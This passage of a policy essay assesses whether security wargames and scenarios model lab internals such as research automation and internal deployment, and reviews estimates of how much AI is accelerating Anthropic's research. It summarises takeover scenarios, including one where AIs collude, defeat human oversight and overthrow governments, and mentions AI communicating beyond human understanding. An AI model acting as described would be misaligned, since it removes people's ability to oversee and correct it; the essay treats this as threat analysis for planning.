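| Predd and colleagues, Two Moonshots | — | At least assumed | — | At least assumed |
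| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CNAS, four phases | — | At least assumed | — | — |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, five scenarios | At least causal | — | — | At least mentioned |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | — | — | — | At least assumed |

No cell in the table is graded "playable". This result is firm for Robot Insurgency, whose players decide how to respond to an attack and how to prevent another, since neither decision lets them affect how a lab develops or uses its models. The result is much weaker for RAND's programme as a whole, because the series has nine scenarios and those outside the table, such as Cyber Surprise, may give players more to do with the labs.

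### AI research automation

Some security planners do consider AI research automation. In The AGI Coup, Pavel and colleagues write that "the deployment of AI systems for AI research and development" brings a period of rapid growth in capabilities, ending in clearly superhuman systems. Those systems then take control, so research automation helps cause the takeover, although it gets only one sentence in the story.

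A stricter reader could say the story only mentions AI speeding up AI research. Pavel and colleagues follow the story with the four assumptions behind it: that capable AIs can have goals contrary to human interests, that human oversight and technical safeguards fail, that AIs work together effectively, and that together they can overthrow governments. The list does not include AI speeding up AI research. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners identify what a plan takes for granted and then choose signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing. A planner who worked from these four assumptions would have no reason to choose a signpost for the pace of research inside a lab.

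When they discuss oversight, Pavel and colleagues return to research automation, this time applied to safety. Some companies plan to use AI to help design and supervise more advanced AI. Pavel and colleagues say that this could make each generation more reliable, but that errors could also build up across generations and produce systems that are capable and untrustworthy. Using AI this way resembles how Agent-4 designs its successor in *AI 2027*.

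Elsewhere, the report leaves out the loop of AIs doing AI research. Its introduction refers to an "intelligence explosion" and cites Aschenbrenner's essays, in which that loop drives the explosion, but Pavel and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a moment when AI accelerates innovation across many fields. The New '90s follows the broader version. America's AGIs speed up research in materials science, biology and manufacturing, but the story doesn't have them speed up AI research.

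Foreign developers in The New '90s are more than a year behind the United States in creating AGI. The scenario would change if American AGIs also sped up algorithmic research tenfold, as OpenBrain's do by June 2027 in *AI 2027*. A one-year lead would then equal ten years of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. Export controls and better security, which help keep rivals behind in RAND's version, would matter less than what the leading lab did with its lead.

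Cass-Beggs and da Mota give research automation a larger role. They say that AI progress could accelerate "possibly due to increasing use of AI to automate" AI research and development. On the next path, many AGI systems running in parallel speed up progress further and reach superintelligence. Research automation is the only cause they name for the accelerating path, though "possibly" leaves room for others. Three of the workshop's five scenarios involve superintelligence, so this process could have produced most of the worlds in the set.

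The British summary is less specific about what causes the acceleration. The Government Office for Science defines Take-Off only by how quickly AI improves and what it can do in 2030. Under capability, it asks whether shortages of inputs will hold progress back, and its examples include computing power, data and algorithms but not human or AI research labour. A department could use Take-Off to test a policy on unemployment without knowing why AI had improved so quickly, but it would need to know the cause to test a policy meant to detect or slow the acceleration.

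The graded sets don't let officials vary the speed-up on its own. The Ottawa paths combine it with every other influence on progress, so officials can compare fast progress with slow progress, but not a lab doing research twice as fast with one doing it 20 times as fast.

### Internal deployment

The case that the scenarios omit lab dynamics is stronger for internal deployment. The AGI Coup depends on it, since an AI company in that scenario uses its own systems for AI research. But Pavel and colleagues don't say how long the systems were in use before outsiders knew about them, and none of their eight scenarios describes a difference between the best model in a lab and the best one on sale. They do measure the gap between the United States and everyone else, which is more than a year in The New '90s.

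In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China have both agreed to limit AGI but continue to develop it, so each has to guess how far the other has got by looking for scientific breakthroughs and sudden changes in economic growth or infrastructure. Officials trying to judge an unreleased model inside an American company would face much the same problem, though the government could also question the company's staff or pass a law requiring it to report. RAND's scenario therefore has most of the elements of an internal-deployment scenario, but governments are hiding the development rather than a company.

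The release gap could also matter in Mushroom Cloud Computing, where China reacts to a lead it perceives. Pavel and colleagues point out that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive a conflict more than its actual capabilities. A Chinese government that could see only public models might underestimate the American lead, while one with spies in a lab might decide it had very little time. Mushroom Cloud Computing doesn't distinguish these cases, though the scenario would run differently in each.

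In Two Moonshots, the company presumably had to run its model to find out that it had passed the threshold, and the government heard about it afterwards, so the exercise implicitly assumes some delay. The length of that delay directly affects how much time the players had, which they found hardest to judge. A company that passed the threshold last week is in a different position from one whose staff have been using the system for six months, and a later version of the exercise could specify how long the company has had the system.

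The CNAS grade is the least certain in the table. Stokes warns that his four phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable", and that this would affect policymakers' decisions. The warning could apply to a system that only its makers use, since it would be hard to observe, but it also fits an AGI that arrives so gradually that nobody can date it, even with full access to the lab. He recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. To detect an unreleased system, the government would need to apply those thresholds to internal models as well as public ones.

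Robot Insurgency is easier to grade because its story would work equally well whether the agents came from a public product, a stolen model or a lab's own servers. The players wanted to know the agents' origin mainly to decide whether to confront China or cooperate with it.

### Compute allocation

Computing power appears throughout the security scenarios, but almost always as something that countries or companies compete to obtain. Pavel and colleagues discuss how export controls on chips could determine whether few or many places can develop AGI, and they asked their interviewees about nationalising computing power. In The New '90s, American data centres are huge and China can't amass enough computing power. In Authoritarian Advantage, China offers to share its computing power to gain influence abroad. None of these examples covers how a lab divides the computing power it has.

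The players in Two Moonshots approached compute in the same way. Capital and looser energy rules would give a company more computing power. The company would then decide how much of it to use for running experiments to speed up its research, serving customers, or testing its models more thoroughly. In the forecast published with *AI 2027*, research experiments take a growing share of compute and alignment takes very little. A government that wanted its support to go toward safety work would have to make that a condition.

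Of the four factors, compute allocation gets the least coverage. The RAND reports on the eight scenarios and on Robot Insurgency omit it, and the coverage in each of the other four falls below the minimum grade. Some of those four may treat it in more detail, but none makes it a main variable.

### Decisions by small groups

The conspirators in *The AGI Coup* are AIs. Pavel and colleagues blame the companies' "hasty AI development processes" for safeguards that don't work. Somebody at each company must have decided to hurry, but the story doesn't say who, or whether anyone objected, so its grade is "assumed". Their interviewees did worry about power becoming concentrated in a few states or corporations, but that worry is about organisations rather than the people who make decisions inside them.

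The British summary of Take-Off has a similar gap. The Government Office for Science writes that "safety is deprioritised amid race dynamics", which attributes the decision to the race and doesn't identify anyone officials could influence. Competition may well push every company in that direction, but some companies' leaders might resist the pressure for longer than others, and a government with some influence over them could make a difference.

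Two Moonshots starts after somebody at the company has decided to tell the government about the threshold and ask for help, and the players have to deal with the result. The company's leaders might instead have kept quiet, told only their investors, or gone to one trusted official.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota are the exception. Their recommendations from the Ottawa workshop include checks and balances inside companies, so that "a single faction such as a CEO and allies" cannot take over their AI systems. They recommend similar safeguards against a political or military leader within a country, and against a single country or faction in the world. They therefore treat a company as a place where people can disagree and one group can win. One of their five scenarios, Hyperpower, has a single superintelligence that its owner can control, and its main danger is global tyranny. If that owner were a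 chief executive's faction, a decision by a small group of staff would be "causal". The recommendation alone qualifies only as "at least mentioned", because it names the danger without making it part of a story.

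## Why do most security scenarios begin after the lab has done its work?

Security planners read the safety scenarios. Pavel and colleagues name Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo in the opening paragraph of their report, then say they want to help policymakers see the broad range of possible outcomes. They explain why they chose their two axes but not why they left other variables out, so readers have to infer the reasons from what planners say about their aims and methods.

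### The people in the room

Mitre and Predd say the key question for RAND's AGI initiative, which began in December 2023, is how the US government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. An exercise about a response naturally opens with the event that prompts it. The players then act as cabinet-level officials, whose most familiar tools are diplomacy, sanctions and military force. Those tools work mainly on other states, and a National Security Advisor has no routine way to change what a company's researchers do next week.

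Girven says RAND's exercises should identify the decisions and capabilities the government might need "on the path to AGI" as well as afterwards. RAND's centre also studies what private-sector decision-makers could do. An exercise could therefore begin inside a company and still serve RAND's stated purpose.

The choice of axes shows a similar preference for things governments can change. Pavel and colleagues chose the number of developers partly because their interviewees kept raising it and partly because American policy can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. By the same standard, a planner who thought the government had no influence over work inside a lab would reject that work as an axis. That belief was more reasonable before California passed its law requiring reports on internal use.

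### Avoiding an argument about AGI

Starting a scenario after AGI exists also avoids the dispute about whether it is coming. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, divides opinion on AI into three camps. One regards AI as overhyped. Another expects it to change society over decades, as electricity did, while institutions adapt. The third thinks AI may become an independent and very powerful actor, possibly within years, and sees the automation of AI research as one way this could happen.

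Officials hear from all three. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general whom Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026), said decision-makers are torn between people who claim AI will end the human race and people who claim it can't add four-digit numbers. That argument could easily take up a two-hour exercise. Stokes avoids it by assuming that AGI is imminent or already here, and Pavel and colleagues by assuming that AGI is possible and will be transformative. Sceptics can then take part without changing their minds.

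But planners can assume that AGI exists without leaving out its history. They could, for example, assume that the company's staff had been using it for six months before telling anyone. Research automation is harder to add, because it is one of the main things the camps disagree about, and a sceptic might reject a scenario that depended on it.

### How assumption-based planning works

Assumption-based planning, the method that Pavel and colleagues drew on, has five steps. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates them with a plan for a romantic dinner. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical government plan.

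| Step | Dinner on a restaurant patio | Responding to the first American AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the plan's assumptions | The guest is free on Friday, the weather will be warm, and the car will start | The company will tell the government promptly, and officials will have months to prepare |
| 2. Find those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable | The guest is free, if this is a first date | The company will tell the government promptly |
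| 3. Choose signposts | The guest declines the invitation | Officials learn about an important internal model from the press |
| 4. Take shaping actions | Phone ahead to reserve a table | Require companies to report internal use |
| 5. Take hedging actions | Ask to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down | Prepare a response that works within days |

An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. Shaping actions make such an assumption more likely to hold, while hedging actions prepare for its failure. Planners find hedging actions by imagining a future in which the assumption has failed and asking what they could do now to prepare.

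Pavel and colleagues adapted the method, keeping their assumptions about AGI constant while they varied two axes. This makes the scenarios easier to compare and helps explain why the labs' internal work doesn't vary between them.

The method doesn't require planners to leave out the lab. Dewar starts with a plan, but Pavel and colleagues were writing scenarios with no particular plan to test, so they didn't have to ask which assumptions a plan depended on. A plan for responding to AGI would almost certainly assume something about when the government finds out, and step 2 would probably identify that assumption.

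Dewar is especially concerned with assumptions that planners don't know they are making. In late 2000, he and his colleagues told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on continued economic growth. The planner was surprised, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered that possibility. In 1987, they found that a proposed US military doctrine relied on America keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The military changed the doctrine in response to address that assumption, though the lead held. These are Dewar's own success stories, and he admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented.

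### Too little evidence

Pavel and colleagues describe their field as "highly undertheorized", so they supplemented academic work with statements from industry, independent journalists and technologists. They found their interviewees by looking for prominent commentators, especially people who had written about AI, technology and geopolitics together. They warn that the interviewees' blind spots may have carried over into their own analysis. Their search favoured people who publish, and employees who know about unreleased models usually can't write about them. Even a panel made up mostly of AI experts may therefore have known little about what labs were doing internally.

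Pruet and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, reach a similar conclusion from their interviews. They say the security community will need better information from the labs, just as Cold War thinking about deterrence depended on technical advice from nuclear scientists.

A shortage of evidence makes it hard to write a realistic scene inside a lab, but it is a poor reason to leave the lab out of a scenario set, because a scenario set should vary what is uncertain. If nobody outside knows how long labs use their models before reporting them, a planner can try one month, six months and a year.

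### When a late start does no harm

The best defence of starting late is that a country gains power from AGI only by applying it, as Stokes of CNAS points out. He adds that the system must do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made much the same point about armed forces to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that can't absorb AI to someone with a wired jaw sitting in front of a feast.

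This defence holds when the conversion is slow and a government has to carry it out. Factories had to be reorganised before electricity made them much more productive. If an army needs five years to change its logistics, it matters little whether a lab used the model internally for one month or six.

Starting a scenario after the lab has done its work fails when a company can use AGI without waiting for anyone else to adapt. A lab already has the chips, code and staff to use a new model for AI research. A model can also be used for hacking with little adaptation. Goldstein (2026) says in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic withheld in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Defenders would have needed time to repair them even if the military was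 slow to adopt AI.

Slow conversion can even make early warning more valuable. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was deployed. These submarines carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. A rival would still have to build the sensors, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration. But a navy that takes decades to replace its submarines would benefit from learning of the acceleration as early as possible.

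Another defence is that a good plan should work however AGI arrives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race to AGI "regardless of the course it takes" and to keep America's long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

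This works best for protection that is already in place. Backup power makes a data centre more resilient no matter when its owner discovered a better training method. Rideout depends more on the lab when a government waits for a warning before it acts, or has to keep updating its defences as the threat changes.

Suppose a lab is 12 months, at its normal pace, from a model that could disable a power grid, and protecting the grid takes six months. A government that hears about the work immediately has enough time. If AI triples the lab's overall pace, the 12 months become four, and if the government also hears two months late, it has two months left. The same plan now fails against the same model because of the research speed-up and the reporting delay. Dewar's book includes a section on linking signposts and warning times, a step that would expose this problem.

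Frelinger and Mueller could reply that the government should protect the grid now. That would solve the problem for the grid, but no government can afford to prepare fully for every threat, so it still has to decide which preparations can wait. Learning more about the labs can also be useful whatever course AI takes. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, recommends giving the government and the public more visibility into automated AI research. One of its criteria is that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if such automation proves unlikely.

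Details about companies also date quickly. Pavel and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 as an example of a top-end model in 2025, citing an announcement of its successors, o3 and o4-mini. A scenario stays current longer if it leaves out model names, test scores and executives' names. But it can still include the delay before a company reports a model and who has the authority to stop its use. Planners can vary both without naming a company, just as they already vary the number of developers.

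### Security writers turn to research automation

By 2026, security writers were giving research automation more attention. Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, responds to a June report from Anthropic on AI that could build its own successors. He thinks Anthropic is right to warn about this but understates both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. He worries that self-improving AI could design new biological weapons, break into military networks, and communicate in ways that humans can't understand.

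Some of Goldstein's technical claims go too far. He expects AI innovation to take "literally seconds" instead of months because AI will continuously rewrite its own code. Even with the 2,000-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland associate with superintelligence, a month's progress in algorithms would take about 22 minutes. Goldstein doesn't explain how AI would avoid waiting for experiments.

Goldstein then turns to arms control, mostly discussing verification, chip manufacturers and China, which he says Anthropic's analysis never mentions. He quotes Anthropic's observation that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and treats this as an obstacle to an international agreement. The US government would have a similar problem finding out about a training run at an American company. He also mentions that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but doesn't discuss how its staff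 used the model in the meantime. He considers who supplies the chips, but not how a lab divides them or who inside a company would decide whether to slow down.

FAS goes further towards treating the lab as a subject for security planning. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable FAS held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with about 80 participants, including two members of Congress. One speaker defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly accelerating AI research. Several argued that competition between companies was driving the race, with governments mostly reacting. If they were right, a scenario that begins with rival states leaves out much of what determines how fast AGI is developed.

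FAS's suggestions after the roundtable include treating the ability to automate research as a signpost and creating trusted channels for labs to report incidents and emerging risks. FAS also suggests more wargames on misuse, loss of control, the rapid spread of AI into sensitive fields, and military escalation. A loss-of-control game could be set inside a lab, but FAS doesn't specify that any of the games should be.

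In *Converging Risks*, published in May 2026, FAS recommends measuring the rate of research automation as an early warning, so that the government could change its priorities in time if the rate rose quickly. FAS also tells policymakers to ask whether evidence about a risk will arrive soon enough to act on, a question that late-starting scenarios tend to obscure. Its other proposed indicators of AI's trajectory cover the supply chain and the use of AI across industries, but not how long a lab has been using an unreleased model or what share of its computing power goes to research.

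The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, funded both FAS projects and helped organise their meetings, so the reports are weaker evidence that security analysts are reaching these concerns independently. The subject is also reaching defence policy by other routes. In its recommendations on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes asking the defence department and intelligence agencies to help write guidelines for protecting model weights from theft.

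FAS warns that measurement could become "dashboard theater" if nobody connects the indicators to decisions, but it doesn't say how much research automation should trigger a response. An official who learned that AI was doing most of a lab's research would still have to decide whether to send in inspectors, ask the company to pause, or keep watching.

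## How much is AI already speeding up research inside the labs?

An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know how much faster a lab's research is going, and AI's share of the work is a poor measure of this. AI could write nearly all of a lab's code without speeding up progress much, because researchers might spend the time they saved waiting for experiments to finish. The best outside estimate covers only Anthropic. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI.

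The worry behind these measurements is the feedback loop described in the safety scenarios, in which each model helps build the next. This loop can run on software improvements alone, because with a more efficient algorithm a lab can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the same chips.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Faster coding speeds up research only so much, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it 10 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times faster. This is Amdahl's law, the rule behind the LessWrong critique of *AI 2027*, and Anthropic has already run into it. In *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 company report that Goldstein was answering, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that human code review became a bottleneck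 once staff were producing much more code. Employees also have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

More of the gain is lost before it reaches the finished model, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, models the pace of software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means how fast researchers effectively work. With computing power fixed, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double that pace. The rest of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up, so Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress overall only 1.75 times as fast.

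Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same chain in reverse, from the pace of progress back to how fast researchers must work. Cotra is at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. If better software alone doubles the pace of progress, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, since training compute still contributes at its old rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 for uncertainty, then squares it on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Months of quick progress will also have used up the easier ideas, so sustaining that pace may now require a speed-up of about 10 times, which Cotra compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

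Greenblatt's and Cotra's numbers differ by a factor of two or more for roughly the same doubling. A government can therefore learn little from a report of "a fourfold speed-up" unless it knows what has sped up.

### When the loop sustains itself

Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so the loop can fade even while AI keeps helping. Whether it does depends on r, the number of doublings in software efficiency for each doubling of total research effort to date.

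Suppose research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, as it would if doubling efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. Since the workforce is also twice as large, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

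| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |

If the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it hits a limit outside the formula, such as how efficient software can be. If it is below 1, AI still helps, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

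Estimating r means comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and small errors matter. If a lab's research effort doubles every year, r = 0.7 corresponds to efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year and r = 1.2 to efficiency growing 2.3-fold. Outsiders can't measure either growth rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Labs have better numbers, but Anthropic kept estimates of algorithmic progress and other material out of METR's public report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some forecasts assume that the loop sustains itself. Under that assumption, Tom Davidson's simple model, which the AI Futures Project used in its November update, reaches superintelligence in about a year.

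### Would a shortage of chips break the loop?

The table assumes that research effort doubles whenever the number of AI researchers does. Critics of a fast takeoff reply that experiments need chips, which better software doesn't create. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective effort by only 1.46 (2^0.55). At an r of 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.22 times as long as the last. The loop would need an r above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, to sustain itself. If researchers and experiments are even harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing.

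One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many tests at that level. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, and the loop again needs only an r above 1. But the value of some ideas may be clear only in tests at close to the scale of the newest models, and those tests will still need a lot of computing power as labs keep building bigger models. Another reply, also made in the debate over *AI 2027*, is that better researchers waste fewer experiments.

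Labs can also buy more chips. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that computing power triples each year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if nobody works any faster. Progress could keep accelerating that way, but it would depend on factories, electricity and investors, all of which a government can watch.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside readers can't check the reasoning. A lab could also have enough chips for a year of twofold progress but not for 20-fold progress.

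The shortage argument applies much more strongly to the later stages of *AI 2027* than to the present. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling the speed of software progress requires researchers to work about seven times as fast. Agent-4's 50-fold speed-up would require them to work about 1,200 times as fast, unless the lab also had more chips or used them much better.

### What the growth in code implies

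Anthropic publishes more figures about its own research than most labs do, and counts of code are the easiest to collect. Its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an Infobae report of October 2026 on the company's securities filing, gives a share above 90% and puts code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

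These figures measure output, and Favaro and Clark say that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa tried to estimate the real gain. His conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before, even if writing it took no time. They produced eight times as much, so they must be substituting code for other work to some extent, perhaps by testing several versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try. In the simplest model that allows this, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research.

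Kwa then varied how easily code replaces other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It made surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 (easy to substitute) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

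Writing eight times as much code would require an enormous speed-up in coding if code is a poor substitute for researchers' other tasks, because they would shift their time to those tasks. A modest speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers would now code nearly all day. These two effects almost cancel.

The main weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, the gain falls to roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. But AI presumably helps with work besides coding, and Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times.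 Under Greenblatt's formula, a gain of 2.8 times would make research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

The near-cancellation happens only because 8 is close to a special value, about 7.4. With the third-quarter figure of 45, the same equations give a gain of 3.7 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 for an elasticity of 2, before any discount for wordy or barely useful code. Counting lines was a tolerable measure in the spring of 2026, but by the autumn it could support almost any conclusion about how fast the researchers were working.

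### What staff and trials report about time saved

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then an internal model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt thought it was far lower, guessing that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast.

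People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) raised other problems with an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in a risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model covered by the report was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but for other reasons.

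Trials have also become less reliable, but in the opposite direction. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to do half their tasks without AI, even at $50 an hour and on work they chose. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. A trial that loses the people and tasks AI helps most will probably understate AI's effect.

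The time AI saves on a task is also different from the value of the result. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent four years on it, so the value to the company is that of having fewer errors rather than that of four years of work. A May survey by METR (2026) asked about time saved and value separately.

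### Can AI decide what to try next?

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude achieves the largest gains when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs haven't become 52 times faster.

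A less structured experiment had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

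Anthropic has also tried to test judgement directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between that suggestion and the researcher's actual next move. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been a good one, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with that record could be valuable as a second opinion, but a lab couldn't yet let it choose what to work on.

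Anthropic nonetheless estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The figure measures who leads the work, so it could keep rising without progress getting any faster if AI took over the easier projects first.

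### METR's measurement of progress itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring what a government would want to know. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

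METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

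The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure is lower because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is also much clearer once internal models are included. The index covers well-specified tasks, and it is beginning to run out of questions that Anthropic's models can't answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure too.

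METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could soon change.

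Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half the credit. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule that out. If labour and experiment compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI's share of the credit depends partly on definition, since the company might never have needed the extra chips without AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because, if nearly half the acceleration needs new chips, the next doubling will cost far more than it would in a software-only loop.

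Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. METR is a credible judge and took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. But most of its argument about the cause depends on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Estimates for Anthropic rose quickly during the year. In April, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the gain as "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the company might already exceed it. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk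 of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

That threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI automation be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's interval extends both below and above 2, so we can't tell from the evidence which of them is right.

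### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about 0.7). They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multipliers cover only algorithmic progress. With algorithms supplying half of normal progress, an overall multiplier of 1.7 means about 2.4 for algorithms, between Agent-1's 2 and the 3 that OpenBrain reaches with Agent-2 in January 2027.

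The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They estimated the 2027 date in several ways.

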